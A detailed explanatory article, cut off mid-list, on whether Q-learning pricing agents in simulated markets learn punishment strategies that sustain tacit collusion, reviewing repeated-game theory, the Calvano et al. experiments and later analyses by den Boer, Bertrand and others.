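# Punishment strategies learned by reinforcement learning pricing agents

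## What counts as collusion, and why does punishment matter to it?

A reinforcement learning pricing agent is a program that learns what price to charge by trying different prices, recording the profit from each, and coming to favour the more profitable ones. Economists study these agents by having two or more compete in a simulated market. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the agents settled on prices well above the competitive level. When one agent was forced to cut its price, a short price war followed, after which both returned to high prices.

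Many economists see that price war as a punishment, and the punishment as proof of collusion, but others disagree. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), an audit of such pricing agents, describes the recorded response to a forced price cut as the literature's strongest evidence of collusion, but disputes that interpretation. To follow the argument, a reader needs to understand the economic theory of how a threat can hold prices up and the learning method that most of the experiments use.

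### The pricing game

Two sellers offer similar products. In every period both choose a price at the same moment, customers buy, each seller collects its profit, and a new period begins. The game has no last period. In the standard simulation a unit costs 1 to make, and each customer buys from one seller, from the other, or from neither. A formula that economists call logit demand gives the share of customers who buy from seller 1:

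share of seller 1 = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The seller with the lower price draws more customers but never all of them, because some prefer the other product even at a higher price. Each seller's profit is its share of customers multiplied by its margin over cost.

At the competitive price, also called the Nash price, neither seller can earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. In this market the competitive price is 1.4729, and each seller earns 0.2229 per period. The monopoly price, 1.9250, maximises the sellers' joint profit and earns each of them 0.3375 per period, 51 percent more than the competitive price does. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one.

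These figures come from *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), which also simplifies the game so that sellers can choose only the two landmark prices. Each cell of the table lists seller 1's profit first.

| | Seller 2 prices high | Seller 2 prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 prices high** | 0.3375, 0.3375 | 0.1180, 0.3679 |
| **Seller 1 prices low** | 0.3679, 0.1180 | 0.2229, 0.2229 |

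A seller that undercuts its rival takes about 78 percent of the customers and leaves the rival with about 13 percent. In a single round, pricing low earns a seller more than pricing high, whether the rival prices high (0.3679 against 0.3375) or low (0.2229 against 0.1180). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sellers who care only about the present round both price low, although both would earn more if both priced high.

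### Cartels, tacit collusion and merely high prices

The oldest way out of the dilemma is a cartel, in which the sellers talk to one another and agree on a price. American law has aimed at such backroom deals for well over a century, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) recounts. Tacit collusion reaches a similar result without the conversation: each seller keeps its price high because of how it expects the others to react. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, remark that lawyers might do better to call it "tacit coordination", since it need involve no communication and no collusion in the legal sense. (The law asks whether there was an agreement, which is a separate test.)

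High prices alone do not amount to collusion. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of firms that lobby a government for a price floor. If they succeed, prices are supracompetitive, but regulation keeps them there and the firms are not colluding. Harrington defines collusion by the sellers' strategies instead of their prices. Firms collude when they use a reward-punishment scheme, a rule that responds to high prices with high prices and to a price cut in a way that harms the seller who made it. Under this definition, one seller's price today must affect what the others charge tomorrow.

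Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition to avoid mistaking a failure to learn for collusion. In an earlier experiment, Waltman and Kaymak let learning programs choose quantities and found that output fell below the competitive level, which raised prices. But output fell even further when the programs had no memory of past actions. Programs without memory cannot punish a rival's price cut, so at least some of those high prices seemed to result from a failure to learn the most profitable strategy.

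Customers pay the same in either case while the prices last, but the prices are less likely to last if the programs have simply failed to learn. A slightly better program could then undercut its rival and keep the gain, and Calvano and colleagues expect that firms would soon discard software that misses such profits. Under a working reward-punishment scheme, a better program would not undercut, because the punishment would outweigh the gain.

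### When a punishment deters

A punishment deters undercutting if the one-period gain is smaller than the discounted loss that follows. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a seller puts on a unit of profit one period ahead. Ivaldi and colleagues relate it to an interest rate r by δ = 1/(1 + r), so the standard simulation's value of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent per period.

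Take the harshest simple rule that the table permits. Both sellers price high until one of them cuts, and from then on both price low for ever. The undercutter gains 0.3679 − 0.3375 = 0.0304, once. In each later period it loses 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146, and the discounted sum of those losses is 0.1146 × δ/(1 − δ). The threat deters when

0.0304 < 0.1146 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ > 0.0304/0.1450 ≈ 0.21.

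At δ = 0.95, a seller that keeps its price high earns 0.3375/(1 − 0.95) = 6.750 in total. One that undercuts earns 0.3679 in the first period and 0.95 × 0.2229/(1 − 0.95) = 4.235 afterwards, for a total of 4.603.

Retaliation can work without lasting forever. Den Boer and colleagues also examine a rule that game theorists call win-stay-lose-shift, under which a seller prices high if both sellers charged the same price last period and low if they did not. Under that rule, a price cut leads to one period of low prices from both sellers, after which both return to the high price. The later loss is only 0.1146 × δ, so deterrence needs δ above roughly 0.27. At a δ of 0.95, the one period of low prices still costs the undercutter more than three times what it gained.

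These thresholds make the threat look somewhat more effective than it is, because with two prices a seller can undercut only by dropping all the way to the competitive price. If the seller could choose any price, its most profitable one-period cut under the demand formula would be to a price of about 1.66. That would earn it about 0.41 and raise the threshold for permanent retaliation to about 0.39. Undercutting is even more tempting when products are identical, since the slightest cut then captures the whole market. For that case, Ivaldi and colleagues get a threshold of 1/2 for two sellers and 1 − 1/n for n sellers, which is 0.67 for three.

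The standard simulation uses a discount factor of 0.95, which exceeds all of these thresholds, so the sellers are patient enough to sustain collusion. It is less certain how far the rival's price falls after a cut, how long it stays down, and whether the cut leaves the deviating seller worse off.

### Which threats are credible

Deterrence also requires that the threatened seller have reason to believe the threat. In addition to a condition on the size of the loss, Ivaldi and colleagues require that retaliating be in the firms' own interest once a deviation has happened. Game theorists formalize this requirement as subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would want to depart at any point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach.

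*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) uses permanent retaliation, which meets the condition easily. Once the rival prices low forever, a seller that went back to the high price would earn 0.1180 per period instead of 0.2229, so it has no incentive to raise its price. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) restates the general result that this kind of reversion can support any outcome that all players prefer to the one-round equilibrium, provided they are patient enough.

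Punishing a deviation by reverting to ordinary competition limits how severe the punishment can be. In *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, Abreu (1986) found that the most effective symmetric punishments have two phases, a stick and a carrot. After a deviation, all sellers earn very low profits for a time, possibly making losses, and then return to the collusive price. The stick also hurts the sellers who impose it, but the carrot gives them a reason to take part, because any seller that doesn't restarts the punishment and delays the return to high profits.

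MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels*, a lecture chapter on game theory, gives two conditions for a carrot-and-stick strategy to work when firms choose quantities. In the carrot phase, steady collusive profit must be worth at least as much as one period of cheating followed by the stick. In the stick phase, accepting the punishment now must be worth at least as much as avoiding it for one period and facing it in the next. The chapter then extends the stick to a price war of several periods, in which the price falls to zero and any deviation restarts the war. Firms willing to fight in the first period are willing to fight in every later one, because the reward gets closer as the war goes on. Abreu (1988) generalized the idea by describing a strategy as an initial path plus a punishment for any departure from it, where refusing to carry out a punishment also counts as a departure.

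Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that a threat of punishment may not deter defection if carrying it out also hurts the punisher. After a defection, the players may agree to skip the punishment, and a player who foresees this has little to fear. The objection applies to the two-price table, where permanent retaliation costs the punisher exactly as much per period as it costs the undercutter. It probably has less force for pricing programs that have no way to renegotiate.

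In all the schemes so far, each seller sees what the others did, nobody cheats, and the punishment never takes place. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models sellers who see only a market price, which also moves with hidden swings in demand. The firms restrict output until the price drops below an agreed trigger, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again. Weak demand alone will sometimes push the price below the trigger. The firms know that no one has cheated, but they fight the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, nothing would stop anyone from cheating. Collusion may therefore be working in a market with recurrent price wars.

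The standard simulation has no hidden demand swings, and each program sees both of last period's prices. Collusion there would not produce the kind of price wars Green and Porter described, so experimenters have to force a price cut to see what follows.

The theory shows that sellers could sustain high prices with threats, but that they could just as well go on competing forever. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that it provides little basis for predicting which of the possible outcomes an industry will reach. In the simulations, the learning process determines the outcome.

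### How Q-learning works

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989. The program keeps a table with one row for each situation it can face and one column for each price it can charge. Every entry is an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing the best-looking prices from then on. A period runs as follows:

1. The program looks up the *state*, which in the standard simulation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period.
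2. It takes an *action*: it charges a price, usually the one with the highest entry in that state's row.
3. It receives a *reward*, its profit for the period.
4. It moves to the new state, which the two latest prices define, and revises the single entry it has just used.

The revision follows a fixed formula:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the new state's row)

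The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Suppose that α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and that the table starts, as it does in the standard simulation, with the profits a seller would earn against a rival pricing at random. With two prices that makes every low-price entry 5.908 and every high-price entry 4.555. Both sellers priced high last period. Now one prices low while the other stays high, so the first earns 0.3679 and lands in a row whose highest entry is 5.908. The revised entry for undercutting is

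0.85 × 5.908 + 0.15 × (0.3679 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 5.919.

Undercutting now looks slightly better than before. If the highest entry in the new row had instead been 4.458, the value of both sellers pricing low forever, the bracket would have come to 4.603, the undercutter's total under permanent retaliation. The entry for undercutting would then have dropped to 5.712. A rival's retaliation can discourage a price cut only if it lowers the entries in the row that follows the cut and the formula then carries the lower value back one step, to the entry for the cut itself.

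The program also sometimes ignores the table and picks a price at random, because if it always chose the price that looked best, it would never learn how the others perform. The probability of a random pick starts at one and decays as e^(−βt), where t counts periods and β is a small number. With β = 0.000004, a representative value in the 2020 experiment, the program still picks at random 37 percent of the time after 250,000 periods, and less than 2 percent of the time after a million. Learning has to be this slow because the program revises only one entry per period and must visit each entry many times. Two prices make a table of 8 entries, but the fifteen prices of the 2020 experiment make 3,375 entries across 225 states.

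### When the rival is learning too

If a single learner keeps trying every price in every state, its table is guaranteed to converge to the true values and its choices to the best possible ones. The proof assumes that the environment is stationary, meaning that the same price in the same state always gives the same odds of each profit and next state.

That assumption fails when the rival is also learning. Early in training the rival prices almost at random, so a price cut has no consequences beyond the current period. The best policy against such a rival ignores history, and den Boer and colleagues calculate that it charges about 1.58 in every state. Later the rival explores less and relies more on its own table. The same price cut in the same state may then start a price war, depending on what the rival has learned. Table entries that were accurate a hundred thousand periods ago reflect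 how the rival used to behave. Den Boer and colleagues call the strategy that each program is trying to learn "a moving target".

Reducing exploration helps the programs settle, but it also leaves them less able to adapt when the other program changes, as *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) points out. The theory of learning against chance or against an adversary does not directly apply either. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that a rival in a pricing game is neither of these, since it pursues its own profit, and that the outcome depends on the structure of the game as well as on the algorithm. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves some results for Q-learning sellers but still describes the case of several learners as much less well understood than that of one.

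Calvano and colleagues accept that two such programs are not guaranteed to settle into stable behaviour or to learn best responses to each other. Both may happen in practice, but the only way to find out is to run the programs until their behaviour stops changing and then examine what they have learned.

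## What did the first experiments with Q-learning sellers find?

Researchers let Q-learning programs set prices long before 2020, but they mostly studied the resulting prices and profits rather than the strategies behind them. In *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Tesauro and Kephart (2002) had two such sellers compete in three model markets. The Q-learning sellers earned more than simpler programs that looked only a short way ahead, and the recurring price wars seen with those programs weakened or disappeared. This could have been collusion, but Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues pointed out in a 2019 draft of their study that, oddly, the more efficient seller earned less than its rival.

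### Low output without any means to punish

*Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) studies firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In its market, the price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 4 to make. Two firms that each maximise their own profit in a single round produce 24 units in total, while a monopolist would produce 18.

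Some of their firms had no memory. Others stored last period's output but gave weight only to current profit, and a third group stored it and also gave weight to future profit, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each run lasted a million periods, and Waltman and Kaymak averaged the results of 100 runs for each setting. The joint outputs below are all for a learning rate of 0.5 and come from the full text, which Waltman reprinted in *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, a 2011 doctoral thesis.

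| Firms | Competitive output | No memory | Memory, no foresight | Memory and foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 21.9 |

Every kind of firm held output well below the competitive level. With four or five firms, those without memory or foresight restricted output more, but with two firms, those with both restricted it the most. Calvano and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the reduction as larger for firms without memory or foresight, and Waltman and Kaymak themselves call the overall difference "not very large". Firms that could not punish anyone restricted output about as much as firms that could, which makes it hard to infer collusion from high prices.

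Waltman and Kaymak traced the result to how their firms explored. A firm was more likely to try the quantity with the lower table entry when the two entries were close. Suppose two firms in their market can each produce either 10 units or 12, which is half the competitive output. They earn 144 each if both produce 12 and 160 each if both produce 10. A firm that produces 10 while its rival produces 12 earns 140.

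When both firms produce 12, the two entries in a firm's table differ by about 4 (144 against 140). When both produce 10, the entries differ by about 16, because a firm that switches to 12 soon finds its rival producing 12 too and learns that 12 is worth 144. The chance that a firm experiments is roughly e^(−gap/T), where the gap is the difference between the entries and T is a number that shrinks during training. Leaving low output requires one firm to experiment, which has a chance of about e^(−16/T). Leaving high output requires both to experiment in the same period, which has a chance of about e^(−4/T) × e^(−4/T) = e^(−8/T). When T is small, the second chance is far larger, so the firms move into low output more easily than out of it.

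Waltman and Kaymak proved this for two firms with two quantities, no memory and a learning rate that is not too low. The argument fails if firms experiment at a fixed rate regardless of what their tables contain. In simulations with a fixed rate, the firms produced the competitive output most of the time.

### The 2020 design

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know what the programs had learned to do, as well as what they earned. They returned to having sellers set prices and used the standard two-seller market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The market's logit demand formula uses 2 for product quality and 0.25 for how different the products seem to customers.

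Each seller can choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, none of which is the exact competitive price. Two sellers who settled on 1.51, the lowest available price above it, would already have a profit gain of about 12 percent, so a small gain in this experiment means very little.

The sellers remember one period, so there are 225 states and 3,375 table entries. One period of memory can be enough for a punishment that lasts several periods, because last period's prices can show how far the punishment has gone. Under win-stay-lose-shift, for example, two low prices mean that the punishment is over.

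Calvano and colleagues tested 100 values each of the learning rate α and the exploration decay β, running 1,000 sessions for every combination. They counted a session as converged once neither seller's preferred price in any of the 225 states had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods, and they stopped any session that reached a billion periods. Nearly all sessions converged, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods.

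Exploration in this design fades with time whatever the tables contain, so Waltman and Kaymak's explanation does not carry over directly.

### High profits and nearly optimal play

The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across the grid. Calvano and colleagues focused on one representative setting, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, in which random exploration alone visits each entry about 20 times. The profit gain there was 85 percent, and sessions took an average of more than 1.5 million periods to converge.

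When the profit gain is 85 percent, prices have risen less than 85 percent of the way to the monopoly level, because profit changes little with price near its peak. For example, if both sellers charge 1.78, the price index is 0.67, but each earns 0.322 per period and the profit gain is 87 percent. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* replicated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and found an average price index of 0.668, which therefore agrees closely with the original profit gain of 85 percent.

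In 28 percent of the representative sessions, both sellers settled on the same constant price. In another 37 percent, each settled on a constant price, but the two prices differed. In the remaining sessions, prices settled into a cycle, most often between two pairs of prices.

To check whether the sellers were playing well, Calvano and colleagues held one seller's final policy fixed and calculated the true long-run profit of every price the other could charge. In 50.5 percent of the sessions, both sellers were choosing a best response in the states they actually visited, which economists call equilibrium on the path of play. Across all sessions, the average loss from not playing a best response on the path was 0.2 percent. Some of this loss came from the coarse price grid, because a seller may round an ideal price up when rounding down would be slightly better.

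The sellers' losses were larger off the path. The average loss over all 225 states was 1.8 percent, and pairs very rarely played best responses in every state, as subgame perfection requires. By that strict standard, most of the learned threats were not credible. Calvano and colleagues considered the on-path losses small enough that even a clever opponent could gain very little from trained sellers, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* disputes this conclusion.

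Profit was a poor guide to how well the sellers were playing. Across the grid, the correlation between profit gain and equilibrium play was only 0.12. In their online appendix, Calvano and colleagues also tried the kind of exploration that Waltman and Kaymak had used, which favours prices with higher table entries. The profit gain was 86 percent, almost the same as before, but both sellers played best responses on the path in only 9 percent of sessions. Learning why a seller keeps its price high requires checking what would happen if the seller lowered it.

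### Forcing a price cut

In the forced-deviation test, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of sellers had settled, overrode one seller's price for one period, and then let both follow their learned policies again. The most common price on which both sellers settled was 1.78, the tenth of the fifteen prices. Against a rival charging 1.78, the most profitable price for a single period is 1.62. The prices after period 1 in this table are averages, and the profits come from putting the prices into the demand formula.

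| Period | Deviating seller's price | Rival's price | Deviating seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 1.62 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.354 |
| 2 | about 1.56 | about 1.54 | about 0.251 |

In period 1 the deviating seller gains about 0.03 in profit. In period 2 the rival cuts its price by about 13 percent, and the deviating seller, which now controls its own price again, also lowers its price. Its profit falls to about 0.07 below the original level, a loss more than twice the size of its gain in period 1. Both prices then rise again, and the punishment ends after about six periods on average. Altogether the deviation costs the seller about 3 percent of its discounted profit, or roughly 0.19 out of 6.45.

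Calvano and colleagues repeated the test for other starting prices and for every possible cut. Most punishments ended after five to seven periods. The deviating seller typically lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The appendix gives a slightly lower figure of 93.6 percent for the most profitable one-period cut across all sessions of the representative experiment, including those with price cycles. The replication found the same pattern, with the rival lowering its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs and the cut being unprofitable in 92 percent.

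The learned response is closer to Abreu's stick and carrot than to the other textbook punishment, permanent retaliation. It differs from Abreu's strategy in that the punishment is milder, with prices staying above the competitive level, and the return to high prices is gradual. No pair learned to retaliate forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that sellers who explore will eventually cut prices by accident, and permanent retaliation would then trap them at low prices until both happened to experiment with higher prices at the same time.

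The size of the original cut makes little difference to the rival's response. Whether the deviating seller drops its price from 1.78 to 1.43 or only to 1.74, the rival's next price is about 1.54. After the large cut, the deviating seller raises its price in period 2 to about 1.56. After the small one, it lowers its price by a further 11 percent, to about 1.55, so both sellers end up far below the initial cut to 1.74. Calvano and colleagues call this overshooting.

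Calvano and colleagues regard overshooting as evidence of punishment. After a small price cut, prices first move further from their usual level, whereas in a stable system returning to its resting point, the departure should be small and shrink over time. In the 2019 draft, they add that winning back customers could explain the rival's price cut but not why the deviating seller also goes lower in period 2. The deviating seller had lost no customers, because its rival had still charged the high price in period 1. They conclude that the deviating seller's policy responds to its own earlier price cut and takes part in the punishment.

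The argument rules out a smooth return to the old prices. It is less decisive against the possibility that, under the learned strategies, almost any unusual pair of prices leads to low prices before the climb begins. Calvano and colleagues' maps of the strategies show something like this. In the session they mapped in detail, prices moved towards the low end from every starting point except the usual one, even when both sellers had departed from the usual price. In 92 percent of sessions, all 225 states eventually led back to the long-run prices. They take this as a sign that the sellers reliably restart cooperation, but critics have used the same feature to question whether the response is a punishment.

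Another piece of Calvano and colleagues' evidence for genuine collusion is weaker than it looks. Across the grid of settings, the rival's percentage price cut had a correlation of 0.76 with the profit gain. But the rival tends to cut to roughly the same level wherever it starts. From 1.70 it cuts by about 10 percent, to about 1.53, and from 1.93 it cuts by about 18 percent, to about 1.58. Higher starting prices therefore lead to larger percentage cuts as well as higher profits, which explains at least some of the correlation.

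### Taking away memory and patience

If punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall when sellers cannot punish or when future losses do not matter to them. Calvano and colleagues tested both cases.

Sellers without memory have a table of only 15 entries and cannot respond to anything a rival did. Their profit gain was 18.5 percent, not far above the 12 percent that the price grid alone could produce. This is the opposite of what Waltman and Kaymak found, and it is the strongest reason to think that the 2020 result is different in kind. However, the control cannot completely separate the effects of adding memory, which makes punishment possible but also expands the table to 3,375 entries and makes the learning problem much harder.

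The second control lowers the discount factor, so sellers put less weight on the profit they would lose in a price war. The profit gain fell steadily, from over 80 percent at the baseline value of 0.95 to 16 percent at 0.35. Theory predicts a fall, but it began well before the discount factor reached the threshold for permanent retaliation, about 0.4.

As the discount factor fell from 0.35 toward zero, the profit gain rose again slightly. Theory does not explain this, because a seller that ignores the future should be the least able to collude. Calvano and colleagues suspect the learning rule is responsible. A table entry holds the whole discounted stream of profits, so the latest profit is only a small part of it when the discount factor is high. They put the effective weight of new information at α × (1 − δ). With α = 0.15, that is 0.0075 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.15 at zero, twenty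 times as much. Entries that change so quickly mostly reflect the rival's latest random prices, and the seller learns less well.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes the size of the fall from 80 to 16 percent harder to interpret. The fall may combine two effects, because the discount factor would change how well sellers learn as well as how much they care about punishment. The direction of the fall still supports the punishment interpretation.

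### Limits the authors acknowledged

Calvano and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and call their conclusions tentative. The most obvious limit is how long learning takes. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, 1.5 million periods would take more than 14 years. Profits begin to rise well before the programs settle, and firms could train their software in a simulation first. But what a seller learns with one partner is of little immediate use with another.

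The market is also simple. Calvano and colleagues added sellers, gave them unequal costs and made demand fluctuate, one change at a time. Each change weakened collusion but did not eliminate it. They did not include lasting shocks that affect only one firm. Such shocks could make punishment much harder to learn, because a rival that sees a lower price would have to work out whether the other seller was undercutting or responding to lower costs.

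Both sellers also used the same learning method, which may have made coordination easier. Calvano and colleagues had no direct comparison with human sellers. They called for tests with different and faster algorithms, and for a better understanding of the learning process, including what might destabilise collusion while the sellers are learning.

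## How can trial and error produce a rule that punishes?

A seller's strategy consists of the highest-ranked price in each row of its table, so a punishing strategy has to form one entry at a time. With fifteen prices, there are too many possible strategy pairs to list (the number has 530 digits). With only the two landmark prices, 1.47 and 1.93, each table has four rows, which gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs. Den Boer and colleagues checked every pair to find the equilibria, then ran the learning programs to see which equilibria the programs reached.

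### Three strategies that are best responses to themselves

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which each seller plays a best response in all four rows, including rows it never visits. There are between one and three such pairs, depending on how patient the sellers are and how much they explore. In each pair, both sellers use the same strategy.

| Last period (own price, rival's price) | Always-low | Permanent retaliation | Win-stay-lose-shift |
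|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | low | high | high |
| high, low | low | low | low |
| low, high | low | low | low |
| low, low | low | low | high |

Permanent retaliation and win-stay-lose-shift differ only in the last row. After both sellers have priced low, permanent retaliation keeps the price low and win-stay-lose-shift raises it again.

If both sellers use win-stay-lose-shift at a discount factor of 0.95 and neither explores, undercutting gains a seller 0.030 now and costs it 0.109 next period. Its total is then 6.672, compared with 6.750 if it leaves its price alone.

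The threat is also credible, because after an undercut each seller earns more in total by pricing low if its rival does too. If it prices low, it earns 0.2229 and the punishment ends, for a total of 6.635. If it prices high, it earns only 0.1180 and the two prices still differ, so the punishment runs for another period and the total is 6.422.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) points out that tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the rival's last move, fails this test. When one tit-for-tat seller undercuts another, the two take turns undercutting each other forever. At these profits, the victim earns 4.92 by retaliating and 6.75 by ignoring the undercut, so it is better off not retaliating.

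### Why punishment cannot form early

While its rival still prices at random, a seller's best response ignores past prices. With two possible prices, the best response is to always price low, which earns an average of 0.295 per period, compared with 0.228 for pricing high. The seller cannot learn that undercutting brings retaliation, because the rival does not retaliate, and the seller gains nothing by punishing a rival that will not react.

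Den Boer and colleagues prove that if the exploration rate is close enough to one, the only equilibrium is for both sellers always to charge the price that does best against random pricing. This holds for any finite set of prices and any discount factor below one. With two prices, they also calculate how far exploration has to fall before other equilibria appear.

Let ε be the probability that the rival picks at random. Half of its random picks land on the price it would have charged anyway, so it departs from its strategy with probability ε/2. Against a rival that otherwise follows win-stay-lose-shift, their equilibrium condition compares two amounts:

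gain now = (1 − ε/2) × 0.0304 + (ε/2) × 0.1049

loss next period = 0.95 × (1 − ε) × [(1 − ε/2) × 0.1146 − (ε/2) × 0.2499]

Exploration raises the gain from undercutting because the rival sometimes prices low by accident, and a seller that prices low in the same period earns 0.1049 more than one that prices high. Exploration also shrinks the loss from punishment. A rival that often prices at random sometimes fails to punish an undercut and sometimes prices low when the seller hasn't undercut, so the seller benefits less from keeping its price high. With no exploration, the gain is 0.030 and the loss is 0.109. At ε = 0.292 both are 0.041, and above that rate undercutting is more profitable.

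Permanent retaliation remains an equilibrium under more randomness, at any exploration rate below 0.515, because its punishment lasts for many periods and the losses add up. Always charging the low price is an equilibrium at every exploration rate.

In den Boer and colleagues' main run, the learning rate is 0.15 and exploration decays as e^(−0.0001t), faster than in the fifteen-price experiment because the table is much smaller. Exploration falls to 0.515 at period 6,633 and to 0.292 at period 12,308. These dates come from a calculation that treats the rival's strategy and exploration rate as fixed, although both change, but they matched the simulations well. Across 1,000 runs, the share of always-low pairs grew until about period 6,633, when permanent retaliation began to appear. Win-stay-lose-shift was negligible until period 12,308 and then spread until about period 40,000.

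### How both tables flip

Once a punishing equilibrium exists, the sellers still have to find it. At this point, most of them price low in every row of their tables. To switch to either punishing strategy, both sellers must learn to rank the high price first in the row that follows two high prices.

The first obstacle is reaching that row, because two always-low sellers get there only if both explore in the same period and both pick the high price. The probability of this is ε²/4, which is about 1 in 47 at period 12,308 and about 1 in 12,000 at period 40,000.

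A simplified example shows what has to happen next. Suppose that both tables hold the exact values of always-low play without exploration, 4.458 for every low-price entry and 4.353 for every high-price entry. From the row that follows two high prices, four things can happen:

- Both sellers price high. The high-price entry rises from 4.353 to 4.386, and it takes four such experiences to bring it level with the low-price entry.
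- The seller prices high and its rival prices low. The high-price entry falls back towards 4.353.
- The seller prices low and its rival prices high. The low-price entry rises to 4.480, which widens the gap.
- Both price low. The low-price entry falls back towards 4.458 if an earlier success had raised it.

Because the sellers are mostly pricing low, the first outcome requires another double accident, and a run of mismatched prices can undo the progress.

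The two tables must also start ranking the high price first at nearly the same time. Suppose one seller now ranks it slightly ahead in this row and the other does not. The next time they reach the row, the first seller prices high and earns 0.1180. Its entry for the high price drops from 4.458 to 4.442, so after one period the high price no longer ranks first.

If both sellers' tables now favour the high price, both sellers price high and return to the same row. Each repetition raises the high-price entry in that row towards 6.750, the value of both sellers pricing high forever. Without interruptions, the entry would cover half the distance in about 92 periods.

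At this point the sellers may be following permanent retaliation, since they still price low after two low prices. The updating formula may explain why few sellers keep this strategy. The next time both happen to price high in that last row, they move to a row now worth up to 6.750. That one experience can raise the high-price entry from 4.353 to 4.713, above the 4.458 for pricing low. Both sellers then return to high prices after a price war, which is win-stay-lose-shift.

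Permanent retaliation is also hard to learn accurately. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) trained a Q-learning program against a rival with a fixed policy of permanent retaliation. The program learned to play the same strategy, but several of its value estimates for the high price stayed far from the true values. After the program first set a low price, the rival set low prices permanently, so the program could no longer observe what cooperation was worth.

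### Where the runs ended

Both sellers ended up using win-stay-lose-shift in 41 percent of den Boer and colleagues' 1,000 runs, permanent retaliation in 2.4 percent and always-low in 3.6 percent. The remaining 53 percent or so ended in pairs of strategies that are not equilibria. Trial and error can therefore produce a working punishment rule from profits alone, but it did so in fewer than half of the runs in this market.

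Both sellers charged the high price in about 75 percent of late periods, but only 43 percent of runs ended in a punishing equilibrium, far too few to account for all the high pricing. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that much of the high pricing does not come from collusive equilibria, and that Q-learning does not "systematically" learn to collude.

Their standard is strict, because a pair fails if either seller could do better in even one row, including a row that never comes up. Some of the 53 percent may include a seller that punishes undercutting but makes a mistake elsewhere. Den Boer and colleagues also construct a pair that is not in equilibrium but whose response to a forced price cut looks like punishment. The 53 percent figure is not comparable with the 50.5 percent of fifteen-price sessions that Calvano and colleagues found in equilibrium, because that check covered only the states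 the sellers visited and did not test whether the strategies punished anyone.

The result also depends on how quickly exploration declines. Den Boer and colleagues varied its decay rate, β, and counted the runs that ended in either of the two punishing equilibria.

| Decay rate β | Period when win-stay-lose-shift becomes an equilibrium | Runs ending in a punishing equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
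| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

If exploration decays quickly, the equilibrium becomes possible early, but too little exploration remains for the double accidents. Slower decay helps only up to a point. Starting exploration at 0.292, which makes win-stay-lose-shift possible from the first period, lowered that strategy's share from 41 to about 36 percent. Den Boer and colleagues infer that the method is inherently slow to learn.

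Making the sellers more patient did not help either. In the simulations, the share of punishing equilibria fell to zero as the discount factor δ approached one, even though a higher discount factor in theory makes punishment a stronger deterrent. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium values, which grow without limit as δ rises, are too far from the starting table for the sellers to reach before exploration fades.

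### A proof that removes the coincidence

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learning can move from always charging the low price to win-stay-lose-shift. In their setup, the program plays against a copy of itself, and both sellers choose prices from the same table. The sellers therefore always switch together, whereas den Boer and colleagues' account needs them to do so by coincidence, which is the hardest of its coincidences to get.

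In the simplest version there is no exploration, and the sellers begin by pricing low in every row. The starting entries are optimistic, which means that some of them exceed what the sellers will actually earn. Learning then has three phases:

1. Both sellers price low and keep revising the same entry, which sinks towards 4.458 in the standard market. It eventually falls below the untouched high-price entry in that row, and the sellers switch to pricing high after two low prices.
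2. They now alternate between two high prices and two low ones. Pricing low after two high prices disappoints them in turn, until its entry falls below the high-price entry in that row.
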